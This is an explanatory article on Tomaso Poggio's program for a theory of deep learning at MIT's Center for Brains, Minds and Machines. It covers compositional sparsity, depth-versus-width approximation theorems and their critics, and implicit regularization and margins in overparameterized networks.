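# Tomaso Poggio's theory of deep learning at the MIT Center for Brains, Minds and Machines

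## What a theory of deep learning has to explain

Deep learning is a way of programming computers by example. Engineers build a network of simple computing units in many layers, feed it inputs for which they know the correct outputs, and adjust the connections between units until the network's outputs are close to correct. Image recognition, machine translation and large language models use this method, but nobody has a complete mathematical account of why it works. Since 2015, Tomaso Poggio, a professor of brain sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a changing group of collaborators have been trying to develop one. Their central claim is that the functions worth learning break down into many functions of a few variables each, and that deep networks can exploit this structure.

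Most of the work came out of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), which Poggio headed. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the center in September 2013. MIT News, in *Artificial-intelligence research revives its old ambitions*, put the initial funding at $25 million over five years, and the McGovern Institute's *Engineering Intelligence* (2018) reported a renewal for five more years and another $25 million. Deep learning theory was a small part of the center's research. The four research themes were child development, social intelligence, the brain's circuits, and the integration of vision, language and motor skills, and Poggio led a theoretical platform that supported them. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017), which reviews the group's first theorems, acknowledges the center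 and its NSF award.

That funding ended on August 31, 2025, according to the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a wider MIT program modeled partly on CBMM. CBMM no longer holds events, but material from past ones is still online. Its summer course at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, has continued, and Kreiman (2026), in *Brains, Minds and Machines Summer Course 2026*, announced an August session with Poggio as one of four directors. Poggio has also continued to write about the theory. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, a short statement of the whole program from January, still lists CBMM as an affiliation.

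### Between Volta and Maxwell

Poggio argues for a theory of deep learning by comparing AI with electricity. Alessandro Volta built the first battery in 1800, and people used batteries for decades before James Clerk Maxwell set out the equations of electromagnetism in 1864. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) place present-day AI somewhere between those two dates because it has produced useful artifacts but still lacks a theory. Poggio had already made the battery comparison some years earlier, in an interview for Pavlus's *Plumbing the Depths of Neural Nets*. He said there that he wanted a theory out of plain curiosity and in the hope that it "can tell you where to go next".

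The second motive is more demanding. Maxwell's equations explained what people knew about magnets and currents, and also predicted electromagnetic waves, which Heinrich Hertz produced in a laboratory about two decades later. By that standard, a theory of deep learning should explain past successes and also make it possible to predict what a network will or won't learn before training it. Poggio and Gabrieli also say the current reliance on engineering intuition and brute force is probably unsustainable. They offer no evidence for that, and the lack of a theory has not stalled progress so far, but the case for a theory doesn't depend on this claim.

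### Networks, weights and errors

The basic part of a network is the unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose a ReLU unit has weights 1 and −1 and bias 0.5. For the inputs 3 and 2, the sum is 1.5, so the unit outputs 1.5. For the inputs 2 and 3, the sum is −0.5, so it outputs 0.

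A layer is a row of such units working on the same inputs, and each layer's outputs serve as the next layer's inputs. Layers between the input and the final output are "hidden". A shallow network, in Poggio's usage, has exactly one hidden layer, and a deep network has more. With N hidden units, a shallow network computes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N·max(0, w_N·x + b_N)

where x is the list of n input numbers, each w is a list of n weights, and the a's and b's are single numbers. That makes (n + 2)N adjustable parameters. The nonlinear step matters more than its simplicity suggests. Without it, a weighted sum of weighted sums would just be another weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

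A network is trained on a collection of examples, each pairing an input with the output the network should give. The true rule connecting inputs to outputs is called the target function. It might take the pixels of a photograph and return the name of the object in it. Nobody can write that rule down, so practitioners train a network to imitate it. The training error is the network's average mistake on the training examples. The goal is a low expected error, which is the average mistake over all the inputs that might turn up. Nobody can compute the expected error, so practitioners estimate it with the test error, the average mistake on examples kept out of training.

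Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the training error. For every weight, the computer works out how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a few examples at each step, which takes much less computation. Because both procedures rely only on the effects of small changes, either can in principle settle at a point where every small change raises the error, even though far better weights exist elsewhere.

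### Three questions that come apart

One can write the expected error of a trained network as a sum:

expected error = training error + (expected error − training error)

The first term is small only if some setting of the weights fits the target and training finds such a setting. The second term, the gap between performance on training data and on new data, needs a separate explanation. A theory therefore has to answer three questions. The approximation question is whether suitable weights exist and how large a network they require. The optimization question is whether gradient descent reaches them. The generalization question is whether a good fit to the training examples carries over to unseen data.

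An answer to one of these questions is of little use without answers to the others. A lookup table that stores every training example and returns zero for everything else has no training error, but it is useless on new data. A network with a single unit will have about the same error on old and new data, but for most tasks both errors will be large. A network may also be big enough to represent an excellent solution that gradient descent never finds.

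Poggio (2017), in a Stanford lecture titled *When can Deep Networks avoid the curse of dimensionality*, stated the three questions in one line each: when and why deep networks beat shallow ones, what the landscape of the training error looks like, and how deep learning manages not to overfit. Overfitting means matching the accidents of the training examples at the expense of the rule behind them, and one would expect it to be a danger in networks with more weights than examples. The same three questions form the subtitle of *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019), a later paper from Poggio's group, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, also starts from this "classical triad". The group has made more progress on some of the questions than on others, and much of what follows depends on which question a given theorem answers.

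### Universal approximation and its price

Approximation looks at first as if mathematicians had settled it long ago. The universal approximation theorem, for which Poggio's Stanford slides credit Cybenko and Girosi among others, concerns networks with one hidden layer. Take any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, such as a cube, and any error ε greater than zero. Then some shallow network stays within ε of the function everywhere in the region. The nonlinear step can be almost anything except a polynomial. (If it were a polynomial of degree three, say, the whole shallow network would be one as well, however many units it had.)

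This is easy to see with a single input. Each ReLU unit adds a line that is flat up to some point and sloped after it, so a sum of N units is a chain of straight segments with up to N bends. With enough short segments, the chain can follow any continuous curve as closely as we like. The proof is harder in higher dimensions, but the result still holds. It also holds for deep networks, because a shallow network is a special case of a deep one.

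What the theorem lacks is any limit on N. One hidden layer is enough in principle, but as Poggio told Pavlus, "it will take an enormous amount of resources". How enormous depends on the number of inputs n, the permitted error ε and the smoothness s of the target, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it and still get bounded results. Poggio gives the number of parameters as

N ∝ ε^(−n/s)

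The exponent comes from counting points on a grid. Suppose the target function is defined on a cube with sides of length one, and we know only that its slope never exceeds some fixed limit, so s = 1. Approximating it to within ε requires its values at points about ε apart. That takes 1/ε points along a line, (1/ε)² on a square and (1/ε)ⁿ in n dimensions. Smoother functions allow a coarser grid, because a polynomial fitted inside a cell of width h has an error of only about h^s. The cells can then be about ε^(1/s) wide, so covering the cube takes about (1/ε)^(n/s) of them.

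With ε = 0.1 and s = 1, one input requires about ten parameters and three inputs require about a thousand. For n = 1000, Poggio's standard example, the count is 10^1000, while the observable universe holds something like 10^80 atoms. Even a small black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 inputs. Poggio (2025), in *Sparse Compositionality*, a set of class slides, connects the figure to CIFAR, a standard collection of photographs that size. Doubling the smoothness s to 2 still leaves 10^500 parameters, and the count stays manageable only if s grows along with n.

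This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. It applies to the number of examples as well as the number of parameters, because if only a limit on the function's slope is known, a learner needs an example near every point where it may have to make a prediction. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), which Poggio co-wrote, classifies the growth in examples under optimization, though most statisticians would put it under generalization.

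Poggio and colleagues state the shallow-network version of the formula as a theorem and add that no reasonable method can achieve a better rate if it assumes only that the function has that smoothness. The grid again gives the intuition. In each cell, one can add a small bump to the function or leave it out, independently of the other cells, without breaking the limit on the slope. Any method that covers every such function needs room to record a separate choice for each of the (1/ε)ⁿ cells.

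Deep networks, like shallow ones, suffer from the curse of dimensionality on arbitrary smooth functions, as Poggio states in his lecture slides. Yet networks with a few million weights classify CIFAR photographs well, so the functions people train networks to learn cannot be typical smooth functions. They must have some further structure, and a theory has to identify it and show that deep networks can use it.

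The weakness in that argument is that the theorem measures error by the worst case over the entire cube, and nearly every point of the cube is a picture of random static that no camera will ever take. A network that did well on real photographs and badly on static would be good enough. Poggio and colleagues concede that average error is more relevant to machine learning. They use the worst case because the distribution of inputs is unknown and a worst-case bound holds for any distribution. That is a fair reason, but it means we cannot tell from the 10^1000 figure alone whether the saving comes from the structure of the target function, as Poggio's theory assumes, or from the narrow range of inputs that occur in practice.

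### Measuring networks and computations

The weights of one layer form a table, the weight matrix, with a row for each unit and a column for each input. The matrix's norm measures its overall size. One common norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights; another is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Because ReLU never stretches anything, the product of the layers' norms limits how much a small change in the input can change the network's output. In his class slides, Poggio treats this product as adjustable. Raising it lets the network fit more functions, and lowering it narrows the gap between the network's performance on old and new data.

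The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them can be made by scaling and adding the others. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 1, every row is a multiple of a single row, and 2,000 numbers are enough to describe the matrix. Low rank is therefore one way a network can be simpler than its number of weights suggests.

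In classification, the margin is how far a network's output is on the correct side of the boundary between classes. Suppose a network outputs a positive number for a photograph of a cat and a negative number for one of a dog. For a cat, outputs of 5 and 0.2 are both correct, but 5 has the larger margin. The size of a margin means little by itself, because doubling all the weights of the last layer, including its bias, doubles every margin without changing any decision. Theorists therefore compare margins with the norms of the weights.

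Polynomial time is the usual dividing line between feasible and infeasible computation. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. For an input of length 1,000, n² is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10^301. The formal definition counts the steps of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. When the answer is a real number, Poggio also requires the time to grow only polynomially with the number of correct binary digits. He treats "efficiently computable" in this sense as a synonym for "practically computable". This convention is generous, since an algorithm that takes n^100 steps would also qualify.

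A Boolean circuit computes with bits, using gates such as AND, OR and NOT wired together without loops. Here, each gate takes a small fixed number of inputs, often two, and a circuit's size is its number of gates. To decide whether a string of eight bits contains an odd number of ones, a circuit can use seven gates that each do this for two bits. Four gates in the first layer handle the bits in pairs, two in the second combine those results, and one in the third gives the answer. For 1,000 bits the same scheme takes 999 gates, whereas a table listing the answer for every possible string would need 2^1000 rows.

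## 2015–2017: why depth helps with functions built from small parts

In 2003, about a decade before deep learning became the dominant approach to computer vision, Poggio and the mathematician Steve Smale wrote that learning theory offered no general argument for machines with several layers. This puzzled them because the visual cortex is strongly hierarchical. By 2017, Poggio and colleagues thought they had such an argument, and they quoted the 2003 passage in their review that year.

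Poggio, Anselmi and Rosasco published the first version of this argument in a CBMM memo of December 2015, *I-theory on depth vs width*. They compared networks by their VC-dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A learner may need more examples when the VC-dimension is larger. For target functions built from functions of two variables, they concluded that the VC-dimension of a suitable deep network grows like the fourth power of the number of inputs, while that of an equally accurate shallow network grows exponentially.

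One step in the memo's argument is invalid. It starts from a known guarantee that r units achieve an error of at most C·r^(−1/(n−1)), where C is a constant, solves for r, and treats the result as the minimum number of units a shallow network needs. But a proof that a million units are enough doesn't show that a thousand are too few. The papers that followed proved a clean theorem for deep networks, but the problem with the claim about shallow networks remained.

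### Functions on a binary tree

The standard example in these papers is a function of eight inputs with this form:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

The seven h's are the constituent functions. A function's arity is the number of inputs it takes, which is 2 for all seven. A computation graph is a diagram without loops that shows which constituent functions feed into which. Here it is a binary tree with eight inputs at the bottom and three levels of functions above them. The circuit that checks whether eight bits contain an odd number of ones has the same shape. A binary tree on n inputs has n − 1 constituent functions, in about log₂ n levels if it is balanced.

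In the early papers, Poggio and his coauthors call such functions "hierarchically local", where "local" refers to low arity. Poggio later named the general property compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of constituent functions whose number grows at most polynomially with n and whose arity stays small and constant.

### The theorem and its proof

Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, stated the theorem for binary trees. It assumes that every constituent function has bounded derivatives up to order s. The network's nonlinear function must be infinitely differentiable and not a polynomial, so a ReLU qualifies once someone rounds off its corner. The deep network must also mirror the target's computation graph, with a small shallow network at each node. To stay within ε of the target everywhere on the cube, the two kinds of network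 then need roughly

shallow: ε^(−n/s) units
deep: (n − 1)·ε^(−2/s) units

The number of inputs has moved out of the exponent, so the deep network escapes the curse of dimensionality on these targets.

The proof has two steps. First, each constituent function has only two inputs, so the old theorem for shallow networks applies with n = 2 and gives about ε^(−2/s) units per node. Second, the errors must not blow up on the way to the top. Suppose the network replaces h₁, h₂ and h₅ with approximations P₁, P₂ and P₅, each accurate to ε. Then

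|h₅(h₁, h₂) − P₅(P₁, P₂)| ≤ |h₅(h₁, h₂) − h₅(P₁, P₂)| + |h₅(P₁, P₂) − P₅(P₁, P₂)|

The second term on the right is at most ε because P₅ approximates h₅ well wherever its inputs lie. The first term is the effect of feeding h₅ slightly wrong inputs. It stays small because h₅ is Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. The theorem uses worst-case error because a node with a small average error could still have a large error on the values that the nodes below it produce.

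How much the errors accumulate depends on that multiple. With the normalization in the 2016 paper, the slopes of a constituent function in its two directions sum to at most 1, so each level adds at most ε and a tree with ten levels has a total error of at most 10ε. For multiplication of numbers between −1 and 1, the slopes can sum to 2. Errors can then double at each level before the new ε is added, and the total can reach about nε. This growth is still only polynomial because a balanced tree has only about log₂ n levels. In a chain of n functions, the same doubling could make the error grow exponentially with n.

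In the earlier example with n = 1000, ε = 0.1 and s = 1, a binary tree has 999 nodes with about 100 parameters each, or roughly 10^5 in total, ignoring constants and accumulated error. If errors add up over the ten levels, each node must be accurate to 0.01 and the total rises to about 10^7. If errors double at every level, the total is nearer 10^11, still far less than the shallow network's 10^1000.

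In their review, Poggio and colleagues extended the theorem to any computation graph without loops. A node with k inputs and smoothness s needs about ε^(−k/s) units, and the network's size is the sum over the nodes, so the hardest constituent function largely determines the total. For example, approximating |x² − y²| as an arbitrary function of two variables with limited slope would take about ε^(−2) units. Treating it as a simple polynomial followed by an absolute value, which has a single input, reduces this to about ε^(−1). The review also gives a version for ordinary ReLU networks.

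In practice nobody knows the target function's graph. The theorem still applies to some extent, because the network's graph only has to contain the target's. But training must then set all the weights in the larger network, including those the target doesn't need. The review also uses the theory to predict that the weight matrices of existing networks should have lower rank than their size allows.

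### Locality or weight sharing

The practical counterpart of the binary tree is the convolutional network, the standard design for images in those years. Each unit looks at a small patch of the picture, often three pixels by three, and units in the next layer look at small patches of the first layer's output. Convolutional networks also use weight sharing: units at different positions apply identical weights, so an edge detector that works in one corner works everywhere. Weight sharing sharply reduces the number of weights, and many people would guess that this is why convolutional networks succeed.

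Poggio and colleagues credit locality rather than weight sharing. In the binary tree with 1,000 inputs, weight sharing would make all the constituent functions on each level identical, leaving about ten different functions instead of 999, a reduction by a factor of about 100. Locality, which limits each function to two inputs, changes the exponent from 1,000 to 2.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They trained two networks with four convolutional layers each, one with shared weights and one with separate weights at every position. The network without sharing had more than 200 times as many weights in its first layer. They also trained networks with two and five layers in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. Both local networks clearly beat both fully connected ones, including the one with five layers, so depth without locality was not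 enough to match them. In the 2017 conference paper *When and Why Are Deep Networks Better than Shallow Ones?*, Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio add that the two local networks "perform similarly".

The result fits the theory, but it is a single experiment on small pictures. Training also shifted and mirrored the pictures at random, which gave the network without weight sharing another way to learn that position doesn't matter. The experiment measured accuracy after training, which depends on optimization and generalization as well as approximation, while the theorem covers only approximation.

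### When a shallow network really fails

The theorem guarantees that a deep network can be small, but it doesn't show that a shallow network must be large on the same targets. The minimum of ε^(−n/s) holds for smooth functions as a class, so it shows only that some function in the class needs a network that large. Functions with a binary tree are a small part of the class, and the hard function may not be one of them. Mhaskar and colleagues concede that their lower bound only establishes that some hard function exists, and that it might be "unreasonably pathological". Even so, they write in their abstract that the theorem settles an old conjecture by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and Yann LeCun had stated it in 2007 as the claim that most functions with a compact deep representation have no compact shallow one. Proving that no compact shallow representation exists requires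 a lower bound for shallow networks on compositional targets, which the theorem lacks.

The 2017 review is more careful, and thanks the mathematician Ohad Shamir for emails that prompted clarifications on lower bounds. It still describes the assumption that the exponential requirement carries over as natural, and gives a theorem for functions of the form f₂(f₁(x)). As printed, the theorem doesn't show a gap between shallow and deep networks. Under the theorem, a shallow network with N units has a worst error of at least 2^(−N/(n−1)), and a deep network with N units has a worst error of at most a constant times N^(−4/n). As N grows, the first bound shrinks much faster than the second, so the bounds allow the shallow network to be more accurate.

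The assumption can't be true of every compositional function. Adding n numbers is compositional, since they can be added in pairs, but a single unit can compute the whole sum, so depth doesn't help. Mhaskar and colleagues also point out that a composition of simple functions can be more complicated than the function it produces, in which case a shallow network is more efficient.

Multiplication is different. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, showed that four units can multiply two numbers u and v. If σ is the network's nonlinear function and σ″(0), its second derivative at zero, isn't zero, then for small u and v

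uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / 4σ″(0)

In the sum σ(t) + σ(−t), the odd powers of t cancel, leaving a constant plus σ″(0)·t². The formula therefore computes (u + v)² − (u − v)², which equals 4uv, and divides by four. Shrinking the inputs and scaling up the output makes the result as accurate as desired, but requires very large weights.

A deep network can multiply eight numbers in pairs, computing four products, then two, then one. Each of these seven multiplications takes four units, for a total of 28. (Lin and colleagues round the total to 4n, which would be 32.) With one hidden layer, the same method needs one unit for each choice of plus and minus signs in ±x₁ ± x₂ … ± x₈, which is 2⁸ = 256 units. Lin and colleagues proved that, under a technical definition of approximation, any network with one hidden layer needs at least that many. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) proved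 this for worst-case error as well, in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*.

This is the lower bound that Poggio's argument needed, since the product is a compositional function on a binary tree. However, the count of 2ⁿ units applies when the network must be able to reach any accuracy, and a fixed tolerance might take fewer. The proof also excludes ReLU. Most of the saving comes from adding a second hidden layer. To multiply 64 numbers, one hidden layer would need 2^64 units, about 2 × 10^19. Rolnick and Tegmark's construction for two hidden layers multiplies the numbers in eight groups of eight and then combines the results, which takes 2,304 units. Using six layers of pairwise products would only reduce the total to 252.

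The exponential gap also depends on the inputs ranging over a continuum. If every input is 1 or −1, the product is the parity function, which records whether the number of −1s is odd or even. The review claims an exponential advantage for deep networks for parity too, citing a classical theorem by Johan Håstad on shallow circuits. But Håstad's circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, which can't add up their inputs as a ReLU unit can. Parity depends only on that sum. A zigzag function with eight straight segments turns the sum of eight inputs into their parity, so eight ReLU units in one hidden layer are enough.

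Other researchers proved that deep networks need far fewer units than shallow ones for quite different functions. Matus Telgarsky started with the tent function, which takes one input, rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it ten times in a row, each time to the previous output, gives a sawtooth with 1,024 straight segments. A deep network builds this sawtooth from 20 ReLU units, two per layer, while a shallow network needs a unit for each bend, or about a thousand. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir used functions of many inputs that depend only on the distance from the origin. Two hidden layers handle these efficiently, but with a single hidden layer the number of units needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

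Both examples are compositional. The sawtooth is a chain of functions with one input each, and a function of distance is a sum of squares followed by a function of one variable. Only Eldan and Shamir's result concerns the number of inputs, and therefore the curse of dimensionality. It shows the value of a second hidden layer more than of great depth. For well-behaved functions, it may be very hard to prove a benefit from greater depth. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) describes a barrier, found by Gal Vardi and Shamir, to proving that such functions need networks deeper than about four layers.

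### Why real tasks might have this structure

None of these theorems is about photographs or speech. Applying them there requires explaining why the functions people care about should be compositionally sparse.

The 2015 memo based its argument on vision. To recognize an object wherever it appears, a simple network can pool its responses over all positions. If the picture contains a second object, the responses to both are mixed in the same pool. A deep network pools over small regions first, so its lower layers can recognize each object without interference from the other. The memo shows that its own proof of invariance fails for shallow networks that pool in this way. Its abstract goes further and says that shallow networks cannot compute position-independent recognition in clutter, a claim that is too strong given the universal approximation theorem.

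Lin and colleagues argued that the laws of physics mostly involve polynomials of low degree, interactions between neighbors, and symmetries, all of which reduce how many numbers are needed to describe a probability distribution. For example, consider the air pressure at a microphone at n successive moments. An arbitrary distribution over these recordings would take infinitely many numbers to describe. If the logarithm of the probability is a quadratic polynomial, (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 numbers are enough. If only neighboring moments interact, the count falls to 2n, and if the rule is the same at all times, it falls to 3. Depth helps because natural data arise in steps. A few cosmological parameters, for instance, determine density fluctuations in the early universe, which determine the background radiation that a satellite records. Lin and colleagues proved that one can work back from the data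 to the cause one step at a time without losing any more information, so the function to be learned is itself a composition.

Mhaskar and colleagues replied that this is a different kind of composition and that their theorems don't support it. The likely reason is the number of inputs, since a step that turns one million-pixel image into another may have a million of them. They had some sympathy for a physical explanation, since many natural processes are local at each of a series of scales. But they insisted that compositionality is a property of the task, never of the image. For example, multiplying all the pixel values together is a compositional task whatever the picture shows.

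In the 2017 review, Poggio and colleagues call the physical arguments unsatisfactory. Local rules can simulate any computation, as in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbors. So the locality of physics does not guarantee that a question about the world can be answered with little computation. They conjecture instead that the structure comes from the wiring of the cortex. No neuron can connect to everything, so brains have to use local algorithms, and these were good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. Language, and the questions people ask about images, would then inherit the same structure.

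The cortex conjecture has an advantage in explaining why deep networks work on text, which human brains produce. It has more trouble with the quantum states of many-particle systems. Lin and colleagues say physicists have applied neural networks to these states, which no brain evolved to handle. Neither side had a proof, and Poggio later turned to a third explanation, based on what computers can compute efficiently.

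### Functions that need depth can be hard to learn

The theorems about depth concern what networks can approximate and don't settle whether optimization will find a good approximation. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), commenting on the physics argument, argues that the really interesting question is how networks find the functions that work. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) constructed cases in which networks fail to find such functions.

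Their simplest case uses the Cantor set. It starts with the line from 0 to 1, removes the middle third, then removes the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. The task is to tell points in the remaining pieces from points in the gaps. A deep network can fold the line so that the pieces lie on top of one another and treat them all at once. A shallow network has to mark the pieces separately, so it needs exponentially many units.

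Whether training succeeds depends on where the gap examples lie. If they all come from the smallest gaps, then with high probability the gradient is zero at the random starting point, and the network does no better than random guessing. The last few pieces cover such a tiny fraction of the line that the bends of a random network almost certainly miss them. The output is then a straight line on each piece, and the contribution to the gradient from the examples in the middle cancels the contribution from those on either side. In experiments with a two-dimensional version, wide five-layer networks reached almost zero error and beat shallower ones when the gap examples were spread evenly over all sizes. When the examples shifted toward the smallest gaps, accuracy fell drastically. The Sierpinski triangle, one of the other fractals tested, showed no such effect once the networks were wide enough.

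Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that this holds in general: if shallow networks can barely beat guessing on a task, gradient-based training of a deep network will fail on it too. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved a version for plain gradient descent, with "shallow" meaning two hidden layers. It follows that gradient descent cannot learn Telgarsky's sawtooth, even though that function clearly demonstrates the advantage of depth.

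The objection only partly weakens Poggio's theory. It rules out tasks on which shallow networks are useless, but allows tasks on which a shallow network is mediocre and a deep one excellent. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz say that real data often look like that. There is also some evidence that training can exploit depth. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* cites an experiment in which networks were trained to tell points inside a ball from points outside it. Networks with two hidden layers outperformed networks with one, even when the shallower networks had many more weights.

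The harder problem is that compositional sparsity doesn't guarantee that a function can be learned. Malach and colleagues note that no efficient statistical-query algorithm, which uses only averages over the data, can learn parity functions unless the relevant bits are given in advance. Gradient descent on the average error uses data in much the same way. Yet parity can be computed by a binary tree of two-input functions, and the product, Poggio's prototype of a compositional function, is a parity function when every input is 1 or −1.

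## 2017–2023: why networks with more weights than examples still generalize

Neural networks can memorize noise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on this training set, but scored 9.78% on test photographs, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the correct labels, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, another network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

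A perfect fit to the training data therefore can't explain good predictions. The result also undermined learning theory's standard explanation, that a model generalizes if it comes from a family too limited to fit noise. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best-fitting network in a family matches random +1 or −1 labels on the training inputs, averaged over many labelings. A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on the gap between training error and error on unseen data, and the classical bounds grow with this complexity. If a family can fit any labels, the complexity is about 1 and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it allows any error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the problem by noting that if the networks came from a simple family, the random labels should have produced a high training error.

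Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, doesn't explain why these networks generalize. Zhang and colleagues found that adding it raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. They suggested looking at implicit regularization, the tendency of the training procedure to find simpler solutions without an explicit penalty. Poggio's group worked on that idea for the next six years.

### A surplus of perfect solutions

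Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning II*, began by considering how many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Each training example gives an equation, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, in which the weights are the unknowns. For example, if a network outputs w₂·w₁·x and the only training example is x = 1, y = 1, the equation is w₁w₂ = 1. Its solutions form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The weights can move along either branch without changing the error.

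To extend this to real networks, Liao and Poggio replaced the ReLU with a polynomial. The network's output is then a polynomial in its weights, so N examples give N polynomial equations in K unknown weights. If K equals N, Bézout's theorem limits the number of isolated solutions to the product of the equations' degrees, which is very large here. If K is larger than N, there are either no solutions or infinitely many, and in the second case they form a set with at least K − N dimensions. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 188,810 weights. With one equation for each of the 50,000 training photographs, its set of perfect solutions would have at least 138,810 dimensions.

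Local minima with a nonzero error, by contrast, should typically be isolated, because setting the gradient to zero gives K equations in K unknowns. Liao and Poggio argued that SGD is more likely to end up in an enormous flat valley than at an isolated point. In their experiments, even plain gradient descent, which lacks SGD's randomness, never got stuck, although its solutions had a test error of 40%, compared with 32% for SGD.

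The argument is rigorous only for polynomial networks. A polynomial can approximate the ReLU closely and still lead to equations with a different number of solutions. The count also includes complex solutions, although weights are real numbers. Later theorems filled some of the gaps. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* (Xu, Rangamani and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that all solutions with a perfect fit to the training data form a single connected set if the first layer has at least 2N units, where N is the number of training examples, and the later layers get steadily narrower. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the first layer would need at least 100,000 units.

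None of this explains generalization, because the count of solutions doesn't depend on the labels. It is the same for random labels, where every perfect solution is useless on new data. With correct labels, some perfect solutions predict well and others badly, so generalization depends on which ones training reaches.

### Growing scale, turning direction

The group's next answer concerned the norms of the weights. If we ignore biases, tripling all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network triples its output. One can therefore divide each layer's weight matrix by its norm and collect the norms in front:

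f(x) = ρ·f_V(x), where ρ = ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_L

Here ρ is the overall scale and f_V is the normalized network, in which every layer has norm 1. Since ρ does not affect the network's decisions, the relevant margin is the normalized one, y·f_V(x), where the label y is +1 or −1.

Training, however, does change ρ. The exponential loss, a close relative of the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, is

L = Σ exp(−ρ·yₙ·f_V(xₙ))

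summed over the training examples. Once the network classifies them all correctly, every margin is positive and a larger ρ always reduces the loss, so ρ keeps growing. This changes which examples count. Suppose two examples have margins of 0.1 and 0.2. At ρ = 10 their terms in the sum are 0.37 and 0.14. At ρ = 100 they are about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the example with the smaller margin contributes over 20,000 times as much. The gradient then comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the decision boundary, and gradient descent turns the normalized weights in the direction that increases their margins.

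The group developed this argument in *Theory III* (2019) and *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*. Poggio, Liao and Banburski gave the most compact version in *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks* (2020). They showed that ordinary gradient descent has the same stationary points for the normalized weights as a procedure that explicitly holds each layer's norm at 1. This is the implicit regularization they were looking for. The process is slow. In a one-layer network, the weight norm ρ grows like the logarithm of training time, so doubling ρ means squaring the number of steps.

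In 2017, Daniel Soudry, Nathan Srebro and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges in direction to the separator with the largest possible margin, if the data are linearly separable. *Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018) announced a similar proof for deep networks, with convergence to a minimum-norm solution. Minimizing the norm for a fixed margin is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin. In June 2019, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li gave a careful proof for ReLU networks without biases and other networks with the same scaling property. They showed that once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and any direction the weights converge to satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin.

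Those conditions don't guarantee even a local maximum of the margin. Gal Vardi, Ohad Shamir and Srebro later found simple networks in which the limiting direction isn't one. The 2020 paper also makes weaker claims than the 2018 memo. It describes the stationary points as likely to be minima, reports that there are many of them with different test performance, and leaves open which ones predict best. Gradient descent also increases margins on random labels, so to explain generalization, the theory must also show that the margins on correctly labeled data are large enough to guarantee a low error on new data.

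### The 2018 linear relationship

Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, tested whether normalization reveals which networks will generalize. They needed networks that all classified the training set perfectly but differed in test performance. To produce them, they trained some networks on partly scrambled labels before switching to the correct ones, and started others from larger random weights. They then divided each layer's weights by their norm and plotted the normalized networks' test loss against their training loss.

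The plot showed no clear pattern before normalization, but afterwards the points lay on a line. For a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the line had a slope of 0.836 and an intercept of 0.377 and accounted for 99.98% of the variation in test loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the slope was 1.0075. The relationship also appeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For networks with ordinary starting weights and no scrambled labels, the points were more scattered, but the line still accounted for about 97% of the variation.

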